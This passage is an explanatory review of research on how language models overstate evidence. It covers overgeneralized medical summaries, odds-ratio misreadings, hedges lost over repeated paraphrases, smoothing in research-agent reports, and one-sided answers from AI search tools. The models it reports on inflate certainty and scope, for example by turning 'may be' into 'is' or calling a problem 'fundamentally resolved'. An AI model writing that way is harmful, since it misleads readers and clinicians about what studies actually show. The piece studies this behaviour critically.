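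The last row comes from an October 2026 paper about how models overstate evidence. The sentence is background in a review of earlier work, and the paper's own measurements don't depend on it. But because the sentence is in the present tense, it now covers models released long after Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025.

The word "overgeneralize" is a subtler change. For this odds ratio, Peters and Chin-Yee counted summaries that contained a generalized conclusion, whether or not the article had one too. A summary that repeated an article's own broad conclusion would count, even though it had not overgeneralized the article.

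"Human-written" also covers more people than the experts who write for *NEJM Journal Watch*. Those experts write for specialists, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalized conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee warn that press officers and marketing departments, who have more reason to hype a finding, might overgeneralize more often.

The 4.85 figure is an average that fits none of the three models well. Four of the study's six sets of 100 summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo. Converted to odds ratios, the coefficients in the paper's table are between 2.1 and 6.5 for those four sets, about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and about 29 for DeepSeek. With one set per model, the combined figure would probably have been higher. So the usual restatement covers too many models and may also understate the result for the newer two.

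People appear to have written these restatements, judging from the pages. The Live Science story carries a journalist's byline, and Singha Roy and colleagues state that AI tools helped with revisions but not with substantive writing. Other restatements kept the study's limits. Grawitch describes the comparison group as human-authored medical summaries, and Dolan (2025), in *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse*, notes that the human summaries may not represent human writing in general.

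### Odds are not shares

"Five times more likely" is the wrong way to read 4.85, because 4.85 is an odds ratio. Most people take the phrase to compare shares. If 10% of human summaries contain a broad claim, they expect about 50% of the model's to contain one. An odds ratio compares odds, meaning the share of cases where something happens divided by the share where it doesn't.

With the plain prompt, 89% of LLaMA 3.3's summaries had a generalized conclusion, compared with 20% of the abstracts.

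- Ratio of shares: 89 ÷ 20 = 4.45
- Odds for the summaries: 89 ÷ 11 = 8.09
- Odds for the abstracts: 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25
- Odds ratio: 8.09 ÷ 0.25 = about 32

The ratio of shares, 4.45, and the odds ratio, 32, both correctly describe the same 200 texts. The odds ratio is much larger because only 11 of the summaries lacked a generalized conclusion, and the odds are calculated by dividing by that small number. Under the accuracy prompt, 93% of the summaries had a generalized conclusion. Those four extra summaries raise the odds ratio from 32 to 53, but the ratio of shares only from 4.45 to 4.65.

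Peters and Chin-Yee report an odds ratio of 39 for this model. This needn't match the raw figure, because their statistical analysis adjusts for prompt and temperature (a setting for how random the output is) and allows for some abstracts leading to broad conclusions more often than others.

Times Higher Education reported that the likelihood of generalization rose to "39 times" in summaries by Llama 3.3. This is impossible as a ratio of shares, because 20% of the abstracts contained generalized conclusions, and even if every summary had contained one, the share would have been only five times as high. The error was already in the paper's results section, where Peters and Chin-Yee describe the older models as "about 2.6 times more likely" to generalize and then write that this tendency increased to 39 times. Because the newspaper's sentence matches the paper's prose, a reader would have to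 check the table of counts to find the error.

In the comparison with experts, converting 4.85 into shares requires knowing how often the experts wrote a generalized conclusion. The table uses invented rates for the experts.

| Share of expert summaries | Share of model summaries at an odds ratio of 4.85 | Ratio of shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20% | 4.1 |
| 20% | 55% | 2.7 |
| 40% | 76% | 1.9 |
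| 60% | 88% | 1.5 |

When an outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of shares, so people in some fields treat them as the same, but broad conclusions are not rare. These conversions are also approximate, because the 4.85 comes from the same kind of statistical model as the 39. Peters and Chin-Yee plot the actual shares for the article summaries in a bar chart, and those are the better basis for a "times as likely" claim.

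A quick test catches the worst cases. If multiplying the comparison group's share by the number in the claim gives more than 100%, the number cannot be a ratio of shares. A result below 100% doesn't show that it is one, so the next step is to look for "odds ratio" or "OR" beside the number in the paper.

### The corrected claims

The 73% result could be reported this way: "Peters and Chin-Yee told LLaMA 3.3 70B to summarize 100 medical abstracts without introducing inaccuracies. 93 of its summaries contained a generic, present-tense or advisory conclusion, compared with 20 of the abstracts. For Claude models, the difference ranged from one fewer to 20 more."

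"Nearly five times more likely" could be replaced with "In summaries of 100 medical articles, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together had higher odds of including such a conclusion than experts writing for *NEJM Journal Watch* (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70)."

"39 times" could be replaced with "When asked simply to summarize the 100 medical abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote such a conclusion in 89 summaries, about four and a half times as many as the 20 abstracts that contained one."

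## How often models overstate a single text they summarize or reword

LLaMA 3.3's rate of 89 summaries out of 100 is at the top of a wide range, and the rate also depends on what researchers count as a change. Peters and Chin-Yee counted summaries with broad claims, while Belem and colleagues counted sentences that sounded more or less certain after a model reworded them.

### Broader claims in summaries

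Peters and Chin-Yee collected the 25 most recent research abstracts, as of December 2023, from each of eight journals. Four were medical journals (*The Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*), and the other four, including *Nature* and *Science*, publish work from many fields. Ten models summarized abstracts, and three of them also summarized 100 full articles on clinical studies from the medical journals.

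In January 2024, the researchers picked four models from 2023 because they were among the most widely used. They tested six newer ones in March 2025. All ten are now old, so their ranking is little help in choosing a model today.

Two coders labelled a text "generalized" if it had a generic, present-tense or advisory conclusion, and "restricted" otherwise. A summary counted as newly broadened if it was generalized but its abstract was restricted. As a check, a third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from. Agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, so other people could apply the same criteria and get similar counts.

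The table gives the results for the 100 medical abstracts when models got the plain request for a summary. Other prompts and settings changed the numbers, sometimes by a lot.

| Text | Generation | With a generalized conclusion, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts | | 20 |
| Claude 2 | 2023 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 34 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | 50 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 2023 | 51 |
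| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tested March 2025 | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tested March 2025 | 40 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Tested March 2025 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | Tested March 2025 | 46 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Tested March 2025 | 65 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | Tested March 2025 | 89 |

The newer models rarely narrowed a conclusion. ChatGPT-4o, for example, introduced a generalized conclusion in 48 summaries and removed one from 3 others. Claude 2, by contrast, broadened the conclusions of 10 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed those of 13.

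Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, and within each company's models the counts mostly support this. Claude's count rose from 19 to 31 to 40, and LLaMA's from 51 to 89. The exception is ChatGPT-4.5, which had a lower count than ChatGPT-4o. The comparison between generations is imperfect because the older models in the table ran through a programming interface at a fixed temperature, while most of the newer ones ran through public websites whose settings are unknown. But both LLaMA models ran through the interface at the same temperature, so this difference can't explain LLaMA's increase, which was the largest.

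Almost all of the older models' net increase in generalized conclusions came from the medical abstracts. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 already had a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of those were medical, which leaves 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals. The models barely changed the multidisciplinary total. The same subtraction gives 88 for summaries by GPT-3.5, 91 for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for LLaMA 2 and 86 for Claude 2.

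That isn't good evidence that models summarize psychology or biology faithfully. If an abstract already has one present-tense generic, a model can broaden every other claim in it without changing the code. The measure works best on texts that start out narrow, as most medical abstracts do. The researchers gave the newer models only medical texts.

For the full articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.72 times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles (95% confidence interval 4.22 to 10.71). The researchers ran ChatGPT-4 on these articles three times, and its odds ratios against the articles, converted from the paper's coefficients, were about 4.8, 4.5 and 9.0. So a gap of that size between two different models could easily be chance.

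### Does the coding count errors or wording?

Grawitch accepts these counts as solid evidence that summaries drift from the phrasing of abstracts, but he doubts that the drift is a mistake. He points out that a summary can count as an overgeneralization even if it says only what many readers would reasonably infer from the study.

Grawitch also objects to using abstracts as the baseline. An abstract is one of the shortest and most cautious parts of a paper. In the Discussion section, researchers interpret their results, connect them to other work and explain why they matter, which usually takes them well beyond the abstract. A summary could therefore be broader than the abstract but still narrower than the Discussion. Grawitch thinks readers expect a summary to do some of this interpreting, so part of what the study detected may be a mismatch between two kinds of writing. He adds that Peters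 and Chin-Yee themselves go beyond their counts when they discuss the risks to science communication.

The study's data support his first point more strongly than he says. For the older models, the paper breaks the changes down by type. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that went from restricted to generalized exactly matches the number that went from past to present tense. For GPT-4 Turbo with the plain prompt, both numbers are 41 out of 200. This is mostly because a generic is, by definition, in the present tense. The headline count therefore seems to have been a count of summaries that moved a result into the present tense. New recommendations were much rarer, at 1 to 10 per 200 summaries.

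Peters and Chin-Yee's case for keeping a summary within the scope of its text applies here, though they weren't replying to Grawitch. Researchers may have left out a recommendation or a general claim on purpose, because their evidence didn't support it. If a model adds one, the reader can't tell that the researchers chose to leave it out.

The comparison with experts is also evidence against the argument that summaries are broad by nature, since the expert summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* were about as narrow as the articles. Grawitch replies that summaries for clinicians are unusually restrained, which is fair, and the study didn't compare the models with people writing for the public. But he overlooks that the researchers also compared the models' summaries with the full articles. If the coders counted conclusions in the Discussion sections, the odds ratio of 6.72 is evidence against much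 of his complaint about abstracts.

The strict standard is right for a reader who needs to know what one study found, but the rates don't measure how many summaries would mislead someone. Some of the changes counted are trivial, such as "was associated" becoming "is associated". The coding also misses serious ones. If LLaMA had written that dulaglutide "was safe and effective" in youths with type 2 diabetes, the sentence would have counted as restricted because it is in the past tense, even though it omits the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks. The true rate of harmful overstatement could be lower or higher than the counts in the table suggest.

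Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same kinds of generalization "did not reliably appear". He calls this an anecdote, and a test on one article can't show how often models overstate. It is still a reason not to assume the 2025 figures hold for later models.

### Whether age groups survive

Checking whether a summary still includes which patients were studied is a more direct test of scope than verb tense. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) checked this for age in *LLMs Do Not See Age*. A drug or procedure that is safe for adults may harm children, so a summary that omits the age group can overstate a finding even if every other detail is right.

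They collected 44 systematic reviews, papers that gather and assess all the studies on a question. Fourteen were about adults, 15 about children and 15 about people aged 60 or over. For each review, a model read the abstracts of the included studies, between 23 and 32 on average, and wrote a substitute for the review's abstract. This is harder than summarizing one text, so the results are only indirect evidence about single-text summaries.

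The researchers then listed the age-related terms in each published review and calculated the share that also appeared in the model's version. The table gives the averages for a prompt that didn't mention age. A second prompt that named the age group had mixed effects.

| Reviews about | GPT-4.1 nano | Qwen2.5 14B | Longformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children | 84% | 97% | 91% |
| Adults | 81% | 78% | 45% |
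| People aged 60 or over | 92% | 98% | 95% |

All three models kept the fewest terms in reviews about adults. Longformer, a 2020 model designed for long documents, lost more than half of them and did significantly worse there than the other two. However, the paper's significance tests compare models rather than age groups, and with about 15 reviews per group, the smaller differences in the table could be noise. The adult figures may be low because writers often treat adults as the default and don't mention their age, but Aghaebe and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

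The lost terms ranged from broad ones such as "childhood" to exact ones such as a mean age or "residents in aged care settings". A summary can lose some of these without becoming broader if another term still identifies the group. Some losses may also have gone uncounted, because the matching accepted any term similar enough in meaning to the original. A vaguer description of the patients could therefore have been counted as a match.

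The same study measured age groups and populations that appeared in a summary but not in the published review. One summary of a review about helping young adults stop smoking included prisoners. For reviews about adults, 74% of Qwen's terms had no match, compared with 12% of GPT-4.1 nano's. It is hard to tell how many of these terms were invented, because the models weren't given the published review, and a term missing from its abstract could have come from one of the studies they were given. With the second prompt, two of Qwen's scores are above 1, which is impossible for a share, so the scoring doesn't fully match its description.

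### How to measure a change in certainty

A model can keep the patients, the dose and the past tense and still overstate a finding by dropping a "may". Belem and colleagues set out to measure this. They start from an imagined score, c, for how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. The change in certainty is the difference between the two texts, and certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which there is any difference:

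- δ = c(reworded text) − c(source)
- certainty distortion = pairs where δ is not 0 ÷ all pairs

δ is positive when the model made the claim sound surer and negative when it made it sound less sure. Both count toward the total.

Nobody can observe c directly, and programs that score one text at a time turned out not to be sensitive enough. One gave a score of 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested the importance" of a disease process. When the researchers changed "suggested" to "strongly support", the score rose only to 0.999.

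So the researchers give both texts to a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, instead of calculating c. They don't tell it which text is the original, and they ask which one states its main finding more confidently. It picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. They ask twice, swapping the order of the texts, because models tend to favor one position. If the two answers agree on the direction but not the strength, the researchers use the weaker one. If the answers point in opposite directions, they count the pair as a tie. The result is a δ from −2 to +2.

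The source texts were 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Five models paraphrased each scientific finding and also rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist might. They paraphrased each X-ray sentence and also simplified it for a patient. Single sentences left the models less room to add unrelated material, which would have confused the comparison.

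### Certainty in science and radiology sentences

The table shows how often the reworded sentence differed from its source in certainty, in either direction.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
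| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The 75% figure includes sentences that understated the source as well as those that overstated it. Of Claude's news-style sentences, 49.6% sounded surer than the source and 25.2% less sure. Gemini's split was almost the same. GPT-5.4 nano made 23.2% surer and 21.1% less sure, so it overstated only slightly more often than it understated.

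In one of the scientific sentences, studies "provide evidence" that growth factors "can be used to engineer a regeneration response" in amputation wounds that don't normally regrow. In Claude's news version, "Scientists have discovered" that the treatment can trigger healing. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence" and changed little. News style seems to lead to phrases like Claude's, but plain paraphrasing produced similar changes. Researchers had written that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time, and Gemini's paraphrase changed "may be" to "is".

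Across the tasks in each field, most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the scientific sentences, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often, and on the X-ray sentences Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the most tentative quarter of the scientific sentences, but lowered it for only 20 to 50% of the most confident quarter. Very tentative and very confident sentences have little room to become more so, but that alone would pull both groups toward the middle about equally. Claude and Gemini even raised the certainty of about 20% of the sentences that were already confident. In one of these, researchers had written "We show" about the lasting effect of a single meal, and Gemini changed it to "Our analysis proves".

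These were mostly small, cheap models, so Belem and colleagues also tried larger ones on two of the tasks. In news style, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences and raised it in 31.7%, while Haiku changed it in 74.8%. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised it in 49.9%, about the same as the smaller Gemini. The full GPT-5.4 changed it in 46.1%, slightly more than nano, but lowered it about twice as often as it raised it (15.1%). On X-ray paraphrases, size made no consistent difference.

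The same judge found a difference in 23.9% of the human-written news versions of the scientific findings. This isn't a fair comparison with the models, because the journalists had more context and different aims. Human annotators would probably find a higher rate, since Wührl and colleagues found increases alone in 33.0% of news pairs.

The lower rates for X-ray sentences come from a sample of 800, half of which the researchers chose because they expressed uncertainty. Ordinary reports contain far fewer uncertain sentences. When the models reworded the whole findings section of 800 reports, each with at least one uncertain sentence, only 2.0 to 5.0% of the sentences changed in certainty.

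The models also paraphrased and summarized 500 full abstracts. The judge matched each claim in the abstract with its counterpart in the model's version, then compared the two. The certainty of 15.0 to 24.8% of the claims changed, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. This part of the study is closest to everyday summarizing and shows the strongest lean toward certainty. Its results are also the least reliable, because no one has checked the matching step against human judgments.

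### Five paraphrases in a row

People often rework a text more than once, or reword something that a model has already reworded. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output until there were five versions, then compared every version with the original sentence.

Most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first paraphrase, but the models kept making X-ray sentences more certain in later paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, that share rose by 13 to 20 percentage points. The share that became less certain stayed nearly flat, and was below 15% for every model except Llama.

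In one chain of rewordings, the description of tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) changed from "could be" to "may be present" and then to "are present". The change from "could" to "may" is slight enough that few people would object. A doctor who compared each version only with the one before might accept every change and end up with a definite diagnosis that the radiologist never made.

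The X-ray sentences contain 4.84 hedges per 100 words and the scientific ones 1.54, so the models had more hedges to weaken in the X-ray sentences. That may be why the results differed between the two kinds of text, though the comparison can't establish it. The jump from 20% to 40% therefore applies to an unusually hedged set of sentences.

### How far to trust the certainty figures

All of these rates are based on GPT-5.4 mini's answers. To check them, Belem and colleagues showed 240 of the scientific pairs to 129 people in the US with at least an undergraduate degree. Each person judged 20 pairs on the same five-point scale.

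The participants didn't agree much with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.25. Other researchers have found similarly low agreement on certainty. The judge's ratings agreed with the average human rating more than a typical participant's ratings agreed with the average of the others. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, was 0.47 for the judge and 0.34 for the typical participant.

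The judge is at least as good a guide to the group's view as one ordinary reader, but that isn't a very good guide, so I wouldn't rely on its verdict about any single sentence. Some of its answers look wrong. For example, a radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and a model reworded this as "difficult to determine whether or not there is fluid". The judge gave the rewording its highest score for added certainty.

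Averaging over hundreds of pairs helps with the direction of the changes more than with the total. Whenever the judge mistakes a tie for a change, the total goes up, but mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out when increases are compared with decreases. In an early test with 100 pairs written to be equally certain, the judge reported 9 increases and 4 decreases. The instructions were slightly different in that test, and a few of the pairs may not have been perfectly equal, but the result suggests that a rate near 13% could be mostly noise. GPT-5.4 nano's 12.5% for simplified X-ray sentences is in that range, while the rates of 40 to 75% for scientific sentences are well above it.

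The total also depends on how big a difference has to be to count. Counting only the "clearly" answers lowers the distortion rate in news-style rewriting from 44.3–75.3% to 4.3–15.6%, because the judge rated most of the changes as slight. Increases still outnumbered decreases for four of the five models, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

The researchers repeated the scoring with a small model trained on human ratings of certainty, which scores each text separately. It found changes in certainty in 28.7 to 41.8% of the news-style sentences. These rates are lower than the judge's but not necessarily more accurate, because the small model misses many increases. Like the judge, it found more increases than decreases in most cases. Its results differed from the judge's for Llama's X-ray paraphrases, where it found increases in 11.8% and decreases in 1.2%. Llama's paraphrases of medical text may therefore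 seem cautious only because of how the judge scored them.

The human check also covered only scientific findings, and the people in the study weren't radiologists. The X-ray results, including the growth over five paraphrases, therefore depend on the judge being as accurate on radiology as on science.

### Why the two sets of rates don't compare

LLaMA 3.3's 89% and its 64.0% for scientific paraphrases have different units, so we can't conclude from them that the model broadens claims more often than it changes their certainty.

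| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues, main experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model wrote | A summary of an abstract or article | One reworded sentence |
| What counts | At least one generic, present-tense or advisory claim about results | Any difference in certainty, up or down |
| Treatment of the source | Counted separately, then compared | Compared in each pair |
| Who scored it | Human coders | A model judge |

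The 89% and the 64.0% aren't directly comparable. A summary with several sentences counts if any one of them contains a generalized conclusion, so it has more chances to be counted than a single reworded sentence. The 89% also includes summaries of abstracts that were already broad, and the 64.0% includes sentences that became more cautious. Subtracting the 20 broad abstracts from the 89 doesn't make the figures comparable, because the result is still a count of whole summaries.

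The two measures can disagree about the same sentence. In one of the scientific findings, researchers concluded that vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat and blood lipids in a group of elderly women. Claude wrote that the program "significantly reduced" abdominal fat. That claim is more certain, but Peters and Chin-Yee's coders would have counted it as restricted because it is in the past tense. LLaMA's sentence about blood clots is broader than its source but less certain. Peters and Chin-Yee's coders would count it as an overgeneralization, while the other measure would probably show a loss of certainty.

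## How reports built from many sources overstate the evidence

A report can correctly describe every study it cites and still overstate what the studies show together. Suppose five trials have tested a drug, and two found that it helped patients. If a report says the drug works and cites only those two, a reader who follows the links will find that both trials exist and support the claim. The reader would have to see all five trials to tell that "works" is too strong.

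To check a summary of one study, a reader compares it with one text. A conclusion drawn from twenty sources may appear in none of them, so the reader has to weigh all twenty. Singha Roy and colleagues call this kind of overstatement smoothing. A smoothed conclusion has three features:

- the report drew it from several pieces of evidence
- some of that evidence supports at least part of it
- as a whole, it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants

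Unlike a fabricated conclusion, an overstated one has some support in the sources, so it can pass a check that tests only whether a cited passage backs a claim. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how well models acknowledge conflicting evidence, compares each claim with every document the model had. Singha Roy and colleagues object that even this can miss conditions that a claim leaves out.

### How SmoothScore grades a conclusion

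To measure smoothing, they built a pipeline called SmoothScore. GPT-5 mini does all the steps except the last, which GPT-5 does.

1. Extract the conclusions. The model copies out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, in the report's own words. It has to keep every hedge and condition, because losing one here would make the report look more overstated than it is.
2. Search for support. For each conclusion, the model goes through every document cited anywhere in the report and collects findings that back it.
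3. Search for qualifications. The model goes through the same documents again for anything a skeptic would raise, such as a contrary result, an unstated condition or a success for a rival method.
4. Group the evidence by aspect, meaning the part of the question that it bears on. In the Emu3 example, this puts the model's good and bad results against SDXL side by side.
5. Score the conclusion from 1 to 5, according to the smallest repair that would make it faithful to the evidence.

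| Score | Repair needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat; the conclusion otherwise stays the same |
| 3 | Change the scope, comparison, cause or confidence; the general direction survives |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion a lot, or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The judge has to consider how broad the conclusion is, because one sound counterexample disproves "this method always works", while a few failures don't disprove "this method can work".

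In one report, an agent predicted that reinforcement learning, especially with rewards that a program can verify, would become a mainstream part of training models to reason. The two searches found 61 items for this prediction and 77 against it. The judge, whose instructions forbid it from treating these counts as votes, still gave the prediction a 2. Many of the objections were that other methods also work, but the agent hadn't claimed that reinforcement learning would be the only one. The prediction needed only a caveat that the method depends on tasks with checkable answers.

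### Seven research agents

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven research agents: four OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search, an April 2026 preview of Google's Gemini Deep Research, and two smaller open systems built for research, DR Tulu and QUEST. The questions came from four existing sets: ResearcherBench (65 questions), the expert-written part of ScholarQA-CS2 (25), DeepResearch Bench II (18) and ResearchRubrics (17). The researchers hand-picked the questions from the last two sets, keeping only open-ended ones that require a lot of synthesis.

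The first three columns of figures are for ResearcherBench, with over 400 conclusions per system. The last column gives the range across the other three sets.

| System | Scored 1 | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 3 or more, other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% | 27.4% | 2.3% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37.0% | 28.9% | 3.2% | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.1% | 51.5% | 3.6% | 45–54% |
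| QUEST | 18.1% | 55.2% | 11.6% | 64–73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.8% | 59.5% | 6.2% | 46–58% |
| DR Tulu | 12.0% | 61.3% | 7.1% | 59–68% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 1.6% | 93.4% | 35.3% | 85–92% |

A score of 3 means that a reader who accepted the conclusion would believe something materially different from someone who read the repaired version. That was true of about a quarter of the main conclusions even for the best system. Scores of 4 and 5 were rare for the OpenAI and Anthropic models but common for Gemini.

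Gemini also wrote the longest reports and cited the most documents, about 39 per report on ResearcherBench compared with 10 for Sol. Most of the evidence suggests that this didn't make the comparison unfair, even though a search for objections will find more of them in 39 documents than in 10. Among reports by the same system, those with more documents scored about the same as those with fewer (a correlation of 0.03), although Sol's reports showed a modest link (0.27). QUEST cited about as few documents as Sol but had five times its rate of severe smoothing.

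Most of the questions were about artificial intelligence or computer science, where results often depend on a particular model, dataset or test. The rates could be quite different for medicine or history, and they don't apply to simple factual questions.

### How far to trust the scores

Two of the paper's authors scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score to 58% and were within one point of each other on 96%. GPT-5 matched the first annotator's score on 56% and was within one point on 93%, so it agreed with that annotator about as well as the second annotator did.

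Agreement was weaker on the conclusions that matter most, those that GPT-5 flagged with a score of 3 or more. The first annotator gave only 62% of these a 3 or more, and so would have passed more than a third of them. Multiplying the rates in the table by 0.62 wouldn't correct them, because the annotator may also have flagged conclusions that GPT-5 passed, and the paper doesn't report how many.

The 73 conclusions came from three systems. Two other models also scored them, and the average scores differ a lot.

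| Scored by | GPT-5.6 Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

All four put the systems in the same order. But GPT-5 rated Luna more favorably than the annotator did and the other two less favorably, and both GPT-5 and Luna are OpenAI models. Favoritism can't explain the order, because judges from Google and Anthropic also gave Luna the best average. It might partly explain why GPT-5 put Luna 0.89 points ahead of DR Tulu, while the annotator put it only 0.20 ahead. With so few conclusions, chance could also account for much of this difference.

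The choice of judge affects the percentages even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same score as the annotator on only 19% of the conclusions and was usually harsher. With Sonnet as the judge, every system's rate would probably have been much higher. The ranking of these three systems is therefore much safer to cite than any single percentage.

### Combined results, lost conditions and final verdicts

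Singha Roy and colleagues describe three patterns that recur across the systems. They illustrate each with examples but don't count how often it occurs.

Agents sometimes draw a conclusion about a combination of methods from sources that studied each method separately. One report covered three ways of reducing the computation a large model needs: discarding redundant input, using only part of the model for each input, and stopping early when further computation isn't needed. It concluded that deploying all three "ensures" that models can stay huge without becoming slow. The judge gave this conclusion a 3. According to the sources, each method can save computation in some settings, but none of them tested the three together. Each method also adds some overhead, so the combined savings might be smaller than the sum of the separate savings.

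Gemini similarly overstated the evidence on fake GPS signals, which attackers can use to mislead self-driving cars. Combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and laser mapping makes a car harder to fool. Gemini wrote that with this combination, even a perfect fake "fundamentally cannot alter the physical reality of the road ahead". No signal can alter the road, but a reader will take the sentence to mean that the car is safe. The sources report failures and delays in detecting the attack.

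Scope expansion is overgeneralization in a conclusion drawn from several sources. One agent wrote that models based on self-attention, the mechanism behind most language models, need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting (learning quirks of the training data). The evidence was about image models of this type, some of which had done well with less computing power in particular comparisons. These image models often have at least as many parameters as their rivals, and they can overfit more when there is little training data. The judge gave this a 4 because the conclusion omitted the conditions behind the results and some of the evidence went against it.

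*DeepFact* (2026) reports the same fault under the name "generalization errors", which include applying a global trend to a specific region without evidence from that region. It found that 27.0% of the naturally occurring claims in its test set were unsupported, but this figure also includes fabricated claims and citations to the wrong paper, so it isn't a rate of overgeneralization.

Agents also declare questions settled too early. Federated distillation lets sites such as hospitals train a model together without pooling their patients' records. One agent wrote that it "fundamentally resolves" the problem of sites having different kinds of data while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the sources, it reduces the data problem and the privacy risk, but performance still gets worse as the sites' data become more different, and privacy attacks remain possible. Deleting the two adverbs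 would not fix the sentence, because "resolves" is also wrong. The judge gave the sentence a 5, but a 4 seems more accurate because changing "resolves" to "reduces" would keep a recognizable part of the conclusion. Human annotators also often disagreed with each other by one point.

### Questions that ask for one side

The agent drew its conclusion about Emu3 when asked which of two approaches "appears more promising and why". An agent that chooses one approach then has to justify the choice, and evidence for the other approach makes that harder. The judge gave this conclusion a 4 because several of the cited studies found that diffusion models, or hybrids of the two approaches, scaled better and used less computing power.

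Singha Roy and colleagues saw more smoothing in answers to comparative questions like this one and in broad overviews, where an agent may generalize one finding to a whole topic. When DR Tulu was asked to describe the Sunflower conjecture, a mathematical problem about patterns in collections of sets, it attributed a result to sunflower arguments that its sources had obtained in another way. That error is closer to fabrication than to smoothing. The researchers base their claim about question types on reading examples. They don't report scores by type of question or try the same question in neutral wording, so the size of the effect is unknown.

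An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), used much more slanted questions. It put 168 debate questions to public AI search and research tools. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A model judge sorted each answer's statements by whether they agreed with the question's slant, disagreed with it or were neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side. A one-sided answer counted as overconfident if its wording got the highest of five confidence ratings.

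| System, as of 27 August 2025 | One-sided | Overconfident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Perplexity's ordinary search gave one-sided answers to over 83% of the debate questions and used very confident wording more than 90% of the time. The deep research version was much less confident but still one-sided in most cases, so more cautious wording doesn't mean that a report covers both sides.

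The researchers also asked GPT-5 deep research why we should ban bottled water, and then why we should not. Each report mostly supported the position in the question, with citations that agreed. The report against a ban, for example, cited a university where plastic bottle waste rose 8.5% after the school stopped selling bottled water.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues counted an answer as balanced if it included even one opposing sentence. GPT-5 deep research left that sentence out more than half the time, although its answers averaged 142 statements across all the study's questions. The study didn't assess whether the answers were right, and a one-sided answer isn't always an overstatement. If someone asks why we should ban bottled water, a list of reasons to ban it doesn't overstate anything as long as the reader knows that it is one side of a debate.

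Copilot's 94.8% is harder to interpret because the study also counts an answer with only neutral statements as one-sided. Only 13.2% of Copilot's statements were relevant to the question, and none of its answers counted as overconfident, so some may have taken no side. Human annotators checked the confidence ratings on 100 answers and mostly agreed with the judge (a correlation of 0.72), but the paper gives no such check for the sorting into sides. All of these systems are more than a year old.

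### What the agents read, and what they never find

Qualifications are often deep inside a paper, in a table or a limitations section, and the agents rarely read that far. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none. It worked almost entirely from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or about 90 words.

Sonnet's 2% rate may understate how much it read, because Singha Roy and colleagues counted only the pages it fetched in full. Anthropic's search tool encrypts the page content it returns, so they could not see how much text the model received from searches.

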